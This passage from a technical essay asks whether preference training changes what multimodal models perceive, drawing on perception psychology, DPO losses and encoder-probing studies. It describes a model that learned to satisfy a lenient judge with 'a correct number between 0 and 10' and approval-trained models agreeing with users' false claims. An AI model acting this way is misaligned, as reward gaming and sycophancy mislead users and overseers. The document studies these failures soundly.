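Levin and Banaji (2006) found that people judge a Black face to be darker than a White face even when both pictures have the same average brightness. Firestone and Scholl considered this the most compelling evidence they had seen that thought affects perception, partly because anyone who looks at the pictures can see the difference. But the pictures also differed in shading. Firestone and Scholl blurred both until most people thought the two faces were of the same race. These people still judged the blurred Black face to be darker, so the shading was enough to produce an effect without any belief that the faces differed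 in race.

Levin and colleagues replied that people could still detect race in the blurred pictures. When participants had to say which face was Black and which was White, 75 to 80 per cent got it right. Firestone and Scholl then asked 100 people the same question about plain black and white squares, and all 100 labelled the black square "African-American". Forcing people to choose between two options can therefore produce consistent answers about a property that isn't there, and a probe with two possible outputs can produce equally misleading results.

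Suppose a model calls lamps green more often in photographs with moving traffic. It might associate moving cars with green lights, but those photographs might also be brighter or taken from further away. A researcher could paste an identical lamp into scenes with moving and stationary cars, then blur the cars until they are unrecognizable. If the bias remains, the meaning of the scene isn't needed to explain it.

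Keeping the pictures the same and changing the observer is safer still, and Firestone and Scholl also recommend it. People differ in many ways besides the one being studied, but a researcher can show the same file, at the same resolution, to two copies of a model that differ only in their training.

### Attention, memory and where perception ends

Golfers who putt well judge the hole to be bigger. Cañal-Bruland and colleagues (2011) found that the effect disappeared when they hid the hole at the moment the player struck the ball, or made people putt around the blades of a moving windmill. Success may therefore affect the judgement only when players attend to the hole. Other experiments have found that things can look larger when people attend to them.

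Firestone and Scholl compare this kind of attention to turning off the lights. That changes what you see, whatever your reason for doing it, but vision still processes its input in the usual way. They call such effects peripheral and don't count them as cases of thought changing perception.

Several commentators think this badly underestimates attention. Beck and Clevenger cite an experiment in which people searched film clips for either humans or vehicles. Responses across the whole ventral visual cortex, which handles object recognition, shifted towards the category they were looking for. De Haas and colleagues gave people an easy or a hard task at the centre of a screen, with identical patterns around it. During the hard task, the brain's representation of the surroundings became blurrier, and the regions of space that neurons responded to moved outwards in early visual areas and inwards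 in a later one. De Haas and colleagues argue that the shifts should have been similar at every level if attention had only changed the input.

Firestone and Scholl reply that attending to a feature is like looking through a tinted lens, and that attention is part of perception. They add that if even some attention is peripheral, experimenters must rule it out. This justifies the control but gives less support to their broader claim that cognition doesn't affect perception. If a person's goal can retune most of the visual cortex, part of the disagreement is about whether to call that an effect of cognition on perception.

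A researcher could rule out the simplest effects of attention by cropping the photograph to show only the lamp. To test the language model's own attention, they could run the model with a neutral remark of the same length, then copy the attention weights from that run into the run with the remark about the green light. If the answer returns to "red", the remark probably worked by changing which tokens the model drew on. If the answer stays "green", the remark may have changed what the tokens contain.

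Memory causes a similar problem, because recognizing something means comparing what you see with what you remember. Gantman and Van Bavel (2014) flashed words and non-words for about a twentieth of a second and asked people which were which. People were more accurate with words related to morality, such as "illegal", than with words like "limited", and Gantman and Van Bavel concluded that moral concerns shape basic awareness. Firestone and Scholl noticed that the moral words were also related to each other, so reading "crime" would already bring "illegal" partly to mind. They also tested words about transport and clothing, which nobody thinks vision prioritizes, and found advantages of 4.3 and 8.6 per cent, compared with 3.9 per cent for moral words.

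They raise the same objection to the experiment in which hearing "pumpkin" helped people detect a hidden picture of a pumpkin. The word may have brought the look of a pumpkin to mind and made a faint trace easier to recognize. For a model, the equivalent control is to mention lawns, limes and emeralds before asking about the traffic light. If this makes the model as likely to answer "green" as the user's false claim does, word association is enough to explain the effect.

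Emberson, another commentator, objects that Firestone and Scholl have no principled reason to exclude memory. She describes an experiment in which people at first saw two separate objects in a picture. After viewing other scenes with the same shape in different positions, half of them saw a single object partly hidden behind something else. Repeatedly viewing the original picture did not have this effect. Emberson concludes that knowledge had changed what they saw, while Firestone and Scholl attribute the change to visual learning from patterns in the input.

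Block suggests adjusting the concept of perception to fit such cases. It could allow for slow changes through learning but exclude mental imagery, which takes a second or more to form, and the immediate effects of thought. This may be sensible for the human mind, but it doesn't help with preference training, where researchers are looking for slow change through learning. They can use the six controls without settling where perception ends, as long as they say which stage of the model they think has changed.

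### Sensitivity and criterion

Signal detection theory can separately measure how well a model sees and how readily it answers "yes". Suppose a model looks at equal numbers of green and red lamps and has to say whether each one is green. A hit is a "yes" to a green lamp, and a false alarm is a "yes" to a red one. The theory assumes that the evidence for green varies from picture to picture along a bell curve, and that the model says "yes" whenever the evidence passes a cut-off.

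If $H$ is the hit rate and $F$ the false-alarm rate, then

$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[z(H) + z(F)]$$

where $z$ converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve. Sensitivity, $d'$, measures how far apart the curves for green and red lamps are. The criterion, $c$, measures where the cut-off lies relative to the midpoint between them. A negative $c$ means that the model says "yes" on weak evidence.

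Suppose that without any remark from the user, the model has a hit rate of 0.80 and a false-alarm rate of 0.20. The corresponding values of $z$ are 0.84 and −0.84, so $d'$ is 1.68 and $c$ is 0. The user then says before each picture that the light is green, and the rates rise to 0.93 and 0.43. Now

$$d' = 1.48 - (-0.18) \approx 1.7, \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,(1.48 - 0.18) = -0.65$$

Accuracy falls from 80 to 75 per cent, although the model distinguishes green lamps from red ones as well as before. It needs less evidence to say "green". If nine in ten of the lamps had been green, the same change would have raised its accuracy from 80 to about 89 per cent. Accuracy alone is therefore a poor guide to whether a model's perception has got better or worse.

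A change in perception can shift $c$ and leave $d'$ unchanged, so $d'$ cannot be treated as a measure of perception and $c$ as a measure of reporting. Witt, Taylor and colleagues (2015) show this in *Signal detection measures cannot distinguish perceptual biases from response biases*. They simulated people judging whether lines were long or short in the Müller-Lyer illusion. The lines were 5 or 7 cm long, perceived length varied with a standard deviation of 1.2 cm, and the simulated people said "long" whenever a line seemed longer than 6 cm. The arrowheads lengthened or shortened the perceived line by 13 per cent. The illusion therefore changed only what the simulated people saw, and their cut-off stayed at 6 cm, but the analysis found a change in $c$ and none in $d'$.

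The arithmetic is easy to check if the splayed heads add the same 0.78 cm to both lines, which is 13 per cent of the 6 cm midpoint. Without the illusion, the hit rate is 0.80 and the false-alarm rate 0.20. With it, they are 0.93 and 0.43, exactly as for the model that heard the user's remark. Lowering the cut-off to 5.22 cm and leaving the perceived lengths alone would give the same rates again. No analysis of hits and false alarms can tell these two cases apart. (If each line grew in proportion to its own length, the gap between them would widen and $d'$ would rise a little as well.)

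Witt and colleagues found published research that mistakenly inferred, from a change in the criterion $c$ alone, that perception had not changed. Two discs that move towards each other and overlap can look as if they pass through each other or bounce. People report more bounces if they hear a sound when the discs meet. Grove and colleagues (2012) found that the sound changed $c$ but not sensitivity, $d'$, and concluded that it affected decisions and not perception. In a different illusion, a single flash accompanied by two beeps looks like two flashes. Other experiments convincingly suggest that this illusion is perceptual, yet Witt and colleagues found that $d'$ barely differed between trials with one beep and trials with two (0.83 and 0.73), while the criterion differed greatly.

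The mistake would be just as easy to make with a multimodal model. If a remark adds the same amount to the log-odds of "green" for every lamp, $c$ will change and $d'$ won't. This could happen because the remark shifted the visual tokens for every lamp towards green, or because it added that amount just before the model answered. $d'$ could also fall without any damage to perception, if the encoder represents the colours as clearly as ever but later layers use that information less consistently.

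To tell changed seeing from changed reporting, researchers need a measurement that doesn't depend on the answer. Xie and Zhang tried this with people. Their participants were more likely to call a patch bright after reading positive words than after negative ones, but no better at distinguishing bright patches from dark ones. That result alone fits either explanation. But the participants' pupils also constricted less after positive words, which Xie and Zhang took as evidence that the patches looked brighter. Firestone and Scholl note that this makes the pupils the mechanism of the effect. A wider pupil lets in more light, so the words may have changed only how much light entered the eye. In a model, researchers can read the visual tokens directly.

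### Wanting and conforming

Response times offer another clue. A diffusion model, in the psychologist's sense, treats a quick choice between two options as a running total of noisy evidence, $x$, which changes over time according to

$$dx = v\,dt + \sigma\,dW$$

until it reaches one of two boundaries. Here $v$ is the drift, or the average rate at which evidence builds up, and $\sigma\,dW$ is random noise. A person can favour one answer because the total starts closer to its boundary, or because the drift leans towards it. Both make that answer more common. But a head start mainly affects quick answers, since its influence fades as evidence comes in, whereas a change in drift also affects slow ones. Researchers usually interpret the head start as a response bias and the change in drift as a change in how people take in the evidence.

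Leong and colleagues (2019), in *Neurocomputational mechanisms underlying motivated seeing*, used this method while scanning people's brains. Participants saw blends of a face and a scene and were paid for correctly saying which was stronger. They also stood to gain or lose money from another player's bet on the answer, which gave them a reason to want one of the two on each trial. Accurate answers would have earned them the most, but their answers still leaned towards what they wanted to see. In the diffusion model, this bias came partly from a head start and partly from a change in drift. The head start was related to activity before the image appeared in the nucleus accumbens, a region involved in anticipating reward, and the change in drift was related to activity in visual areas that respond selectively to faces or scenes.

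Social pressure seems to work somewhat differently. In *Social influence and perceptual decision making* (2014), Germar and colleagues applied a diffusion model to quick visual judgements that people made under the influence of others' opinions. In both experiments, social influence changed how people took up evidence but not their decision criteria. If this is right, people who conform are sometimes reporting what they actually see.

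Both studies are better evidence for changed seeing than a shift in $c$ would be, but neither rules out attention. Someone who hopes for a face may look for eyes and a mouth, which would change the drift and the activity in face-selective areas without any deeper effect on vision. A version of Witt and colleagues' objection also applies. A person might change what they count as neutral evidence, so that a balanced blend now counts slightly in favour of a face, and this would appear as a change in drift in a diffusion model. The brain data make that explanation less likely for Leong's participants, but Germar's analysis used only choices and response times.

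Response times are of little use with a language model, because every word takes it the same number of layers, however difficult the question.

### Swapping encoders between copies

Researchers with access to a model's parameters can train three identical copies of it on different rewards and then swap the copies' vision components. This is roughly like training three identical people on different rewards and then exchanging their eyes and visual cortex, which nobody can do.

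Researchers would start with one model that has been through supervised fine-tuning and keep an untouched copy. They would then give three other copies the same amount of preference training on the same images, questions and pairs of answers, with every parameter free to change. The preferred answer in each pair would be the one that matches the label for the accuracy copy, the one that raters liked better for the approval copy, and one picked at random for the shuffled copy. The shuffled copy shows the effect of more training on these images and answers, so changes that also appear in it can't be due to approval.

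The next step is to swap the encoders of the untouched model and the approval copy. As an invented example, when a user wrongly says a light is green, the untouched model might agree 10 per cent of the time and the approval copy 40 per cent. Comparing the two hybrids' rates with these helps to show whether the change is in the encoder or the rest of the model.

| Encoder | Language model | Change is in the language model | Change is in the encoder | Change needs both parts |
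|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untouched | Untouched | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Approval | Untouched | 10% | 40% | 12% |
| Untouched | Approval | 40% | 10% | 12% |
| Approval | Approval | 40% | 40% | 40% |

A change in the encoder can make the model more likely to agree with the user, even though the encoder never receives the user's words. Suppose a red lamp normally adds 3 to the log-odds of "red" over "green", and the user's remark that it is green subtracts 2.5. The total is 0.5, so the model answers "red" 62 per cent of the time. If training reduces the lamp's contribution to 2, the total falls to −0.5 and the model answers "red" only 38 per cent of the time. Without the remark, the same reduction would lower the figure only from 95 to 88 per cent.

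A transplanted encoder may also fail because it no longer matches the language model. The two adjust to each other during training, so the approval copy's encoder might represent red as clearly as before but in a form that the untouched language model can't use. The hybrid would then make more mistakes of every kind, about shapes and positions as well as colours. Transplanting the encoders from the accuracy and shuffled copies would show how much of this damage comes from the swap itself. The researchers could also freeze both halves of each hybrid and train a new projector between them on neutral captions. If the errors disappear, the encoder had kept the information and the mismatch caused the errors. If only the hybrid with the approval encoder still mistakes red lamps for green, it would be reasonable to say that rewarding approval has changed what the model sees.

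If transplanting the encoder makes no difference, the change may still lie in how the language model processes visual information. Researchers could then transplant the encoder together with the first few layers of the language model, then add a few more layers at a time. If the extra agreement first transfers when certain layers are added, those layers are the ones to examine.

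## What preference training can and cannot reach inside the model

Swapping encoders between copies of a model is informative only if preference training could change them. Developers often freeze the encoder before preference training starts, so every copy has the same one. Even when training can change the encoder, the preferences may do little to reward the model for using the picture.

### From the answer back to the encoder

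For each training example, direct preference optimization (DPO) needs an image $m$, a question $x$, a preferred answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *MDPO*, write the loss, the quantity that training tries to make small, as

$$L = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid m,x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid m,x)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid m,x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid m,x)}\right)$$

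$\pi_\theta(y\mid m,x)$ is the probability the model in training gives an answer, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the probability from a fixed reference copy, usually the model after supervised fine-tuning. Each fraction measures how much more probable training has made an answer. The loss compares the two fractions, $\beta$ scales the difference, and $\sigma$ maps the result to a value between 0 and 1. The loss shrinks as that value approaches 1.

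Suppose raters preferred "green" to "red" for the photograph of the red light. Both answers are one word long, so the expression in brackets is $\beta$ times the change in the log-odds of "green" over "red" since training began. At the start this change is zero, so the loss is ln 2, about 0.69. Wang and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.1. If the model initially gave "red" a probability of 95 per cent and "green" 5 per cent, a change of about 3 in the log-odds makes "green" the likelier answer, but the log-odds have to change by 22 before $\sigma$ reaches 0.9. The loss therefore keeps pushing the model towards "green" long after "green" has become the likelier answer.

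A larger $\beta$ keeps the model closer to the reference copy, because a smaller change is then enough to make the loss small. But the loss compares only the probabilities that the model and the copy assign to answers, not their internal states, so the encoder could change a good deal without penalty as long as those probabilities stayed about the same.

Training adjusts each parameter according to the gradient, which measures how a small change in that parameter would change the loss. Write $\phi$ for the encoder's parameters, $u$ for the vectors it produces, $v$ for the visual tokens that the projector makes from them, and $\Delta$ for the whole expression inside $\sigma$. For the traffic light, the chain rule gives

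$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \phi} = -\beta\,\sigma(-\Delta)\;\frac{\partial (z_{\text{green}} - z_{\text{red}})}{\partial v}\;\frac{\partial v}{\partial u}\;\frac{\partial u}{\partial \phi}$$

The factor $\sigma(-\Delta)$ starts at one half and shrinks as the model learns to satisfy the preference. The three derivatives propagate the signal back through the language model to the visual tokens, through the projector, and into the encoder.

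When a user calls a red lamp green, the remark reaches the language model as text, without passing through the image encoder. The encoder therefore receives a training signal only to the extent that the answer depends on the visual tokens. If the language model ignores the lamp in the image, the derivative of the answer with respect to those tokens is close to zero, and the encoder will hardly change however much raters like "green". The same preference pushes the encoder to represent red lamps as greener when the language model does rely on the image. The encoder is thus more exposed to a bad reward in a model that uses images well. However, the gradient gives only the direction of each small training step, so it is a poor guide to the size of the total change.

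The reinforcement learning signal follows the same path. In the version *InternVL3.5* (2025) describes, training makes an answer more probable if it scores above the average score of several answers to the same question, and less probable if it scores below.

If developers freeze the encoder, preference training does not change $\phi$, and a probe on the encoder's vectors will give the same result before and after. Training can still change how the later parts process those vectors. Suppose the encoder separates red from green along one direction in its vectors. A trainable projector could shrink that direction almost to nothing, and the language model would then have trouble recovering the colour. Freezing the projector too keeps the visual tokens unchanged as they enter the language model, but their later states can still change. The late layers may matter most for what such training achieves,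 since *What does RL improve for Visual Reasoning?* (2026) reports that the gains from reinforcement learning disappeared when those layers were frozen.

### Which models freeze the encoder

Alibaba froze the encoder of Qwen2.5-VL during supervised fine-tuning and DPO, according to the *Qwen2.5-VL Technical Report* (2025). The DPO stage used preference data with images and preference data with only text, and went through each example once. If this training made Qwen2.5-VL more likely to agree that a red light is green, the change must be in the parts of the model after the encoder.

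Qwen is less clear about the successor, Qwen3-VL. Qwen updated only the language model when the smaller models learned from stronger ones, but does not say whether it froze the encoder during supervised fine-tuning or reinforcement learning.

The text of the InternVL3.5 report, which describes another family of open models, also doesn't specify which parts of the model two of its training stages update. In the first of these, the developers used about 200,000 preference pairs with a loss that combines DPO with two other terms, one for the quality of individual answers and one for reproducing good ones. They then applied reinforcement learning to about 70,000 questions. The report gives only the formulas for these two stages, but it does specify that a later stage trains a small component to choose how finely to represent each part of an image and freezes everything else.

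Freezing the vision encoder can affect performance. *Semi-off-Policy Reinforcement Learning for Vision-Language Slow-Thinking Reasoning* (2025) compares frozen and trainable encoders in two earlier InternVL models with 38 billion parameters, and freezing gave better average results in both. The paper suggests that training on long chains of reasoning may disturb the fit between vision and language. Average scores can't show whether the trainable encoder lost information or merely stopped matching the language model.

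Newer work mostly freezes the encoder for this last stage. *WeVisOne-VL* (2026) trains the encoder and projector during the second and third stages of supervised fine-tuning, then freezes both for 593 steps of reinforcement learning. *ASTERISM* (2026) applies reinforcement learning to three models from the Qwen and GLM families with the encoder and projector frozen throughout. *Read Before You Use* (2026) does the same with two sizes of Qwen3-VL. The stated reasons are to concentrate training on how the language model handles evidence, to preserve what the encoder has already learned, and to save computing.

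Freezing the encoder protects it from a reward for agreeing with users, but also prevents it from learning from a reward for recognizing small or dim lamps. *EmbeddingGemma 2* (2026), a report on a model that converts images and text into vectors for tasks such as search, describes frozen encoders as common in multimodal models but the evidence for them as mixed. The model's developers found that training the Gemma 4 encoder greatly improved its results on multimodal tasks, although the encoder was already strong.

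Some researchers do let preference training update the encoder, and *RL makes MLLMs see better than SFT* (2025) measured DPO's effect on it. Outsiders can't tell whether the leading closed models are trained this way. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have not published which parts of these models their preference training updates, and they keep the parameters private, so outsiders can't compare an encoder before and after training. Some tests that need only a model's outputs are also impossible on closed models. *To See or To Please* leaves them out because its measurements require the probability of every vocabulary entry at every step.

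### Preferences that ignore the picture

A trainable encoder still learns little about images from preferences that don't depend on them. Feng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *PEA-DPO*, make this precise by splitting a model's preference for one answer over another into two parts:

$$\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid m,x)}{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid m,x)} = \underbrace{\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}}_{\text{from the text}} + \underbrace{\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid m,x)}{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid m,x)}{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}}_{\text{added by the image}}$$

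A model's preference for one answer over another is the sum of the preference it would have without the picture and what the picture adds. The DPO loss depends only on this sum. If the preferred answer in the training data is always the more polite one, or always repeats the colour the user mentioned, training can reduce the loss by increasing only the preference the model would have without the picture.

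The training data can rule this out. Suppose a data set contains the same question twice, once with a red light and once with a green one, and raters prefer the correct colour each time. A change that adds $s$ to the log-odds of "green" for both photographs helps with one pair and hurts with the other. The combined loss is

$$-\ln\sigma(\beta s) - \ln\sigma(-\beta s) \;\geq\; 2\ln 2$$

and it is smallest when $s$ is 0, which is where training started. The model can only do better by treating the two photographs differently. But if raters preferred "green" in nine cases out of ten, the model could lower its average loss from 0.69 to 0.33 without distinguishing the photographs at all.

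If the text alone shows which answer in a preference pair is preferred, training on that pair gives the model no extra reward for using the image, and the text may offer an easier way to learn the preference. The model can still use the image, and the gradient still passes through any visual tokens that affect the answer.

Wang and colleagues tested whether this happens in practice. They trained Bunny-v1.0-3B, a small multimodal model, on 10,000 preference pairs, once with the images and once with all of them removed. On MMHalBench, which tests whether models describe things that aren't in the picture, the version trained without images did as well as the other, or slightly better. Adding more preference data also did not reliably improve ordinary DPO.

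The two versions could have reached similar scores in different ways, so the result doesn't prove that they learned the same thing. The improvement from ordinary DPO was also small. It raised the score, which GPT-4 assigns on a scale from 0 to 6, from 2.11 to 2.28, and lowered the rate of answers with invented content from 58 to 56 per cent, or about two answers on a benchmark of 96 questions. Still, the images don't seem to have contributed much. In examples from Wang and colleagues, when a question described the picture falsely, the model trained with ordinary DPO also tended to accept the description.

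Reinforcement learning can have the same problem if the program or model that scores the answers isn't strict enough. *GLM-4.5V and GLM-4.1V-Thinking* (2025) describes pilot experiments in which a model learned to answer a counting question with "a correct number between 0 and 10", and the judge accepted it. Such an answer is right for most pictures, so the model could earn the reward without counting anything.

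During reinforcement learning, the Qwen team included tasks such as counting objects in counter-intuitive pictures and reading clocks, to correct strong but mistaken assumptions left over from supervised fine-tuning. The usual answer is wrong in these cases, so the model can't answer correctly without using the image.

### Making the image part of the preference

Researchers have also changed the loss itself. Wang and colleagues kept ordinary DPO but added a second comparison, in which the answer stays the same and the image changes:

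$$L_{\text{image}} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid m_w,x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid m_w,x)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid m_l,x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid m_l,x)}\right)$$

Here $m_w$ is the original picture and $m_l$ is a copy with some of the information removed by random cropping. If training makes an answer more probable by the same factor whatever the picture shows, the two terms rise together and the loss stays the same. The model can reduce this loss only by making the answer depend more on the picture.

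mDPO also has a third term. Ordinary DPO compares two answers, so training can lower its loss by making both less probable, as long as the rejected answer's probability falls further. The third term discourages this by rewarding the model for keeping the preferred answer at least as probable as it was in the reference copy.

Feng and colleagues take a similar approach but choose the damaged picture more carefully. They make 30 versions of the image, each with a random 9 per cent hidden, and keep the one least similar to the original as measured by the image network CLIP. They assume this version has lost something important, perhaps the lamp rather than a patch of sky. Their final loss drops the reference copy and instead requires the preferred answer to outscore the rejected one, and the complete picture to outscore the damaged one, by a minimum margin.

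The researchers want to solve "visual insensitivity", their term for a model's failure to distinguish a picture from a copy without its crucial details. Their direct evidence comes from 200 samples, for which they compared the language model's state at the last token with and without those details. The two sets of states largely overlapped, both in the original model, LLaVA-1.5, and after ordinary DPO. This is weaker evidence than it may seem, because pictures differ so much from one another that the two sets could overlap even if removing the details changed the state consistently for every picture. A probe might detect that change.

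Both methods reduced invented content in descriptions. In the table, MMHalBench scores run from 0 to 6. The second column gives the share of descriptions that mention an object that isn't there, and the third gives the share of real objects the model mentions.

| Model and training | MMHalBench score | Descriptions with invented objects | Real objects mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bunny-v1.0-3B | 2.11 | 43.0% | 75.6% |
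| Bunny with DPO | 2.28 | 44.3% | 74.1% |
| Bunny with mDPO | 2.96 | 27.0% | 67.4% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 2.19 | 54.7% | 51.8% |
| LLaVA with DPO | 2.14 | 49.0% | 55.1% |
| LLaVA with mDPO | 2.39 | 35.7% | 52.4% |
| LLaVA with PEA-DPO | 3.02 | 4.3% | 46.7% |

PEA-DPO used different preference data from the other two methods, so the image comparison can't explain the whole drop from about half of all descriptions to 4.3 per cent. The data came from an earlier project, RLAIF-V. Feng and colleagues list that project's own version of LLaVA, which learned only from preferences between answers, at 3.00 on MMHalBench and 16.0 per cent for invented objects. PEA-DPO's MMHalBench score was almost the same, but its rate of invented objects was much lower. PEA-DPO scored 2.44 on MMHalBench with only the comparison between answers and 2.81 with only the comparison between images, so both seem to help.

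Some of the improvement may come from caution. PEA-DPO's model mentions fewer real objects than the original LLaVA, and Feng and colleagues acknowledge that it tends to avoid uncertain claims. The same is true of Bunny with mDPO. A model that became more reluctant to mention objects would name fewer absent ones and fewer real ones, even if it were no better at telling them apart. Caution is unlikely to explain all of the improvement, because on another test PEA-DPO found about as many real objects as one strong rival method (52.3 against 54.5 per cent) and invented far fewer.

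Training on image comparisons doesn't always beat ordinary DPO. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Importance Sampling for Multi-Negative Multimodal Direct Preference Optimization*, trained LLaVA-1.5-7B in several ways on the same data, about 5,000 pairs with human feedback on individual parts of each answer. Averaged over five benchmarks, ordinary DPO improved on the original model by 21 per cent and mDPO by only 0.2 per cent. Their own method, which compares the correct picture with several varied wrong ones, gave a 30 per cent improvement, but 22 per cent when the wrong pictures were picked at random. Ordinary DPO probably did well because the human feedback focused on details a rater could check only by looking at the picture. If so, better pairs can provide much of the improvement that a new loss is meant to bring.

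Another option is to build preference pairs that favour words which depend on the image. Favero, Zancato and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Modal Hallucination Control by Visual Information Grounding*, measured this dependence by comparing a model's probabilities for the next word with and without the picture. As LLaVA's captions got longer, the picture's influence faded and invented objects became more common. They therefore changed how the model picks words, boosting those that the picture made more likely. For DPO, they used the resulting text as the preferred answer and text written without the picture as the rejected one. In the 13-billion-parameter LLaVA, DPO reduced the share of invented objects by 28 per cent, compared with 25 per cent from the change in word selection alone.

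None of these losses guarantees that the model uses the picture in the right way. A model might learn to recognize cropping or masking and become less confident whenever it detects either. Replacing PEA-DPO's chosen masks with a black image still gave a score of 2.90, so which details are removed may not matter much.

A reward for agreement could make the image comparison harmful. If raters preferred "green" for a photograph of a red light, the comparison would train the model to give "green" a higher probability with the intact photograph than with the damaged one. The model would learn to treat a red light as evidence for "green". If the encoder is trainable, this could come closer than ordinary DPO to changing what the model sees, because repeating the user's word wouldn't satisfy the loss.

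### A repair that backfired

In *To See or To Please*, Hong and Quan used DPO to try to stop a model from answering questions about blank images as if they showed something. They gave Qwen2.5-VL-7B questions from a separate training pool, once with the real picture and once with a black one. They used the response to the real picture as the preferred answer and the response to the black one as the rejected answer, which gave them 3,087 pairs.

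After training, the model made up answers for 99.7 per cent of black images, up from 45.8 per cent. Its accuracy on real pictures fell only from 72.1 to 71.1 per cent, so an ordinary benchmark would have shown almost no sign of the problem.

Hong and Quan think the model learned to reproduce the preferred kind of text without learning to use the picture. The way they chose the training pairs suggests a more specific explanation. Their labelling rule was meant to select cases where the model detected the blank image but answered anyway. They later found that it also selected many correct refusals, in which the model responded that the image was black. On their test questions, about 65 per cent of the Qwen2.5-VL-7B cases that met the old rule were correct refusals. If the training questions were similar, roughly 2,000 of the 3,087 pairs had a correct refusal as the rejected answer. The model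 could satisfy all of those pairs by never describing an image as black. Hong and Quan corrected the rule and recalculated their results, but did not repeat the training with better pairs.

The model probably detected that the picture was missing but failed to report it. After training, blanking the picture raised the log-probability per token of sentences such as "The image is completely black" by 9.04, compared with 3.85 before training. Even so, the model almost always gave a made-up answer.

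Hong and Quan's second attempt used successful chains of reasoning as the preferred answers and the model's original mistakes as the rejected ones. Accuracy on complex reasoning questions rose by 24 percentage points, but accuracy on questions about whether an object was present fell from 85.4 to 46.3 per cent, and overall accuracy fell by 10.7 points. The model had become too cautious on yes-or-no questions about real pictures. Yet when they showed it an unrelated picture, in 49.2 per cent of cases it reported seeing objects that the question only implied, up from 15.1 per cent.

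## Whether reward-based training changes visual representations

Hong and Quan measured the answers of the models they tried to repair and the probabilities behind those answers, but neither measurement shows whether training changed the vision encoder. Checking that requires taking the encoder out of the trained model and testing it without the language model, as Junha Song and colleagues did in *RL makes MLLMs see better than SFT* (ICLR 2026). They found that RL, which in their paper is mostly DPO, improved the encoder.

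### The same encoder after DPO and after supervised fine-tuning

Song and colleagues built models from SigLIP2 image encoders (86 million to 1 billion parameters) and Qwen2.5 language models (0.5 to 7 billion). They first trained each whole model on about 3.2 million examples. Then they trained two copies on the same 20,000 images and questions, updating every parameter. They used SFT on the preferred answers for one copy, and DPO on pairs of preferred and rejected answers for the other. Because both copies were trained on the same images, extra training on images can't explain a difference between their encoders.

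The preference pairs are a random sample from MMPR, a data set that covers general questions about pictures, science, documents and geometry. Software generated the pairs, so the preferences don't reflect which answers people liked. If a question had a known answer, responses that reached it became the preferred ones. Otherwise, the software cut a model's response in half, had the model finish it without the picture, and used the result as the rejected answer. One question asks whether there are curtains on the window. Both answers say yes, but one describes the curtains as floral and the other as white. Pairs like this reward accurate description rather than pleasing a user.

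Song and colleagues detached each encoder after training and trained a linear probe to sort its outputs into the 1,000 categories of ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. They also froze the encoder and trained a small network to label each patch of an image by what it shows, such as wall, road or sky. This test, called segmentation, measures whether the encoder's outputs preserve information about where things are.

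| Model | Last stage of training | ImageNet accuracy | Segmentation recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| SigLIP2 with Qwen2.5-1.5B | SFT | 48.5% | 30.2% |
| SigLIP2 with Qwen2.5-1.5B | DPO | 50.5% | 30.9% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | SFT | 52.0% | 33.7% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | Reinforcement learning | 53.9% | 35.5% |

The differences between DPO and SFT are small but consistent. DPO also gave better segmentation than SFT with all six encoders tested. The main ImageNet test used visual tokens that had passed through the projector, but DPO did better on the encoder's own output too, so the projector can't fully explain the differences.

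Another test compared the encoders with five language models that had never been connected to them. It measured whether images that an encoder represents similarly have descriptions that a language model also represents similarly. Encoders trained with DPO matched all five language models more closely than encoders trained with SFT did.

Song and colleagues then mapped which parts of a picture had the largest gradients during training. With DPO, these were mostly in the area the question was about. With SFT, they were more scattered. The researchers suspect that the contrast between two answers is responsible, and the loss shows how that could work. Suppose the two answers about the curtains share a beginning $s$ and then diverge into endings $e_w$ and $e_l$. The shared words have the same probability in both answers, so they cancel:

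$$\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid m,x)}{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid m,x)} = \log\frac{\pi_\theta(e_w\mid m,x,s)}{\pi_\theta(e_l\mid m,x,s)}$$

DPO therefore learns only from the words that describe how the curtains look. SFT also trains the model to produce "Yes, there are curtains on the window", most of which it could copy from the question. When the model was asked to describe a whole photograph, the two methods produced similar maps. Each map comes from about 20 steps of training on a single example, so the maps illustrate the explanation but are weak evidence for it.

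The last row of the table covers reinforcement learning proper. A program rewarded the model for drawing accurate boxes around objects, and the encoder again did better than after SFT. The closest Song and colleagues came to rewarding approval was testing LLaVA-RLHF, an existing model whose rewards came from a second model trained on human preferences. Its average benchmark score was 1.5 points higher than a version trained with SFT, but its training code keeps the encoder frozen, so the result is not evidence of how human approval affects an encoder.

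### Improvement or less damage

A gap between DPO and SFT doesn't prove that DPO improved anything, because SFT might have damaged the encoder more. Song and colleagues used a learning rate five times higher for SFT because the two methods work best at different rates. *Mitigating Forgetting Between Supervised and Reinforcement Learning Yields Stronger Reasoners* (2025), which compares SFT and reinforcement learning for reasoning, also reports that SFT changed the parameters much more in every layer.

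When Song and colleagues increased the amount of training data, the DPO encoder got better at ImageNet and the SFT encoder did not. This suggests that the improvement is real. If DPO only damaged the encoder less than SFT does, more training data shouldn't help.

The other result comes from PIVOT, a procedure that uses preference training with the aim of producing better encoders. An encoder that had been through both stages of training was frozen and attached to a new language model, and only the projector and the language model were trained. This resembles swapping encoders between copies, except that the new language model can adjust to the encoder during training. The table gives average scores on 16 benchmarks.

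| Encoder | Original | Trained, ending with SFT | Trained, ending with DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| SigLIP1, 400 million parameters | 50.9 | 52.2 | 53.2 |
| SigLIP2, 400 million | 52.4 | 54.6 | 55.6 |
| SigLIP2, 1 billion | 53.9 | 55.4 | 56.7 |

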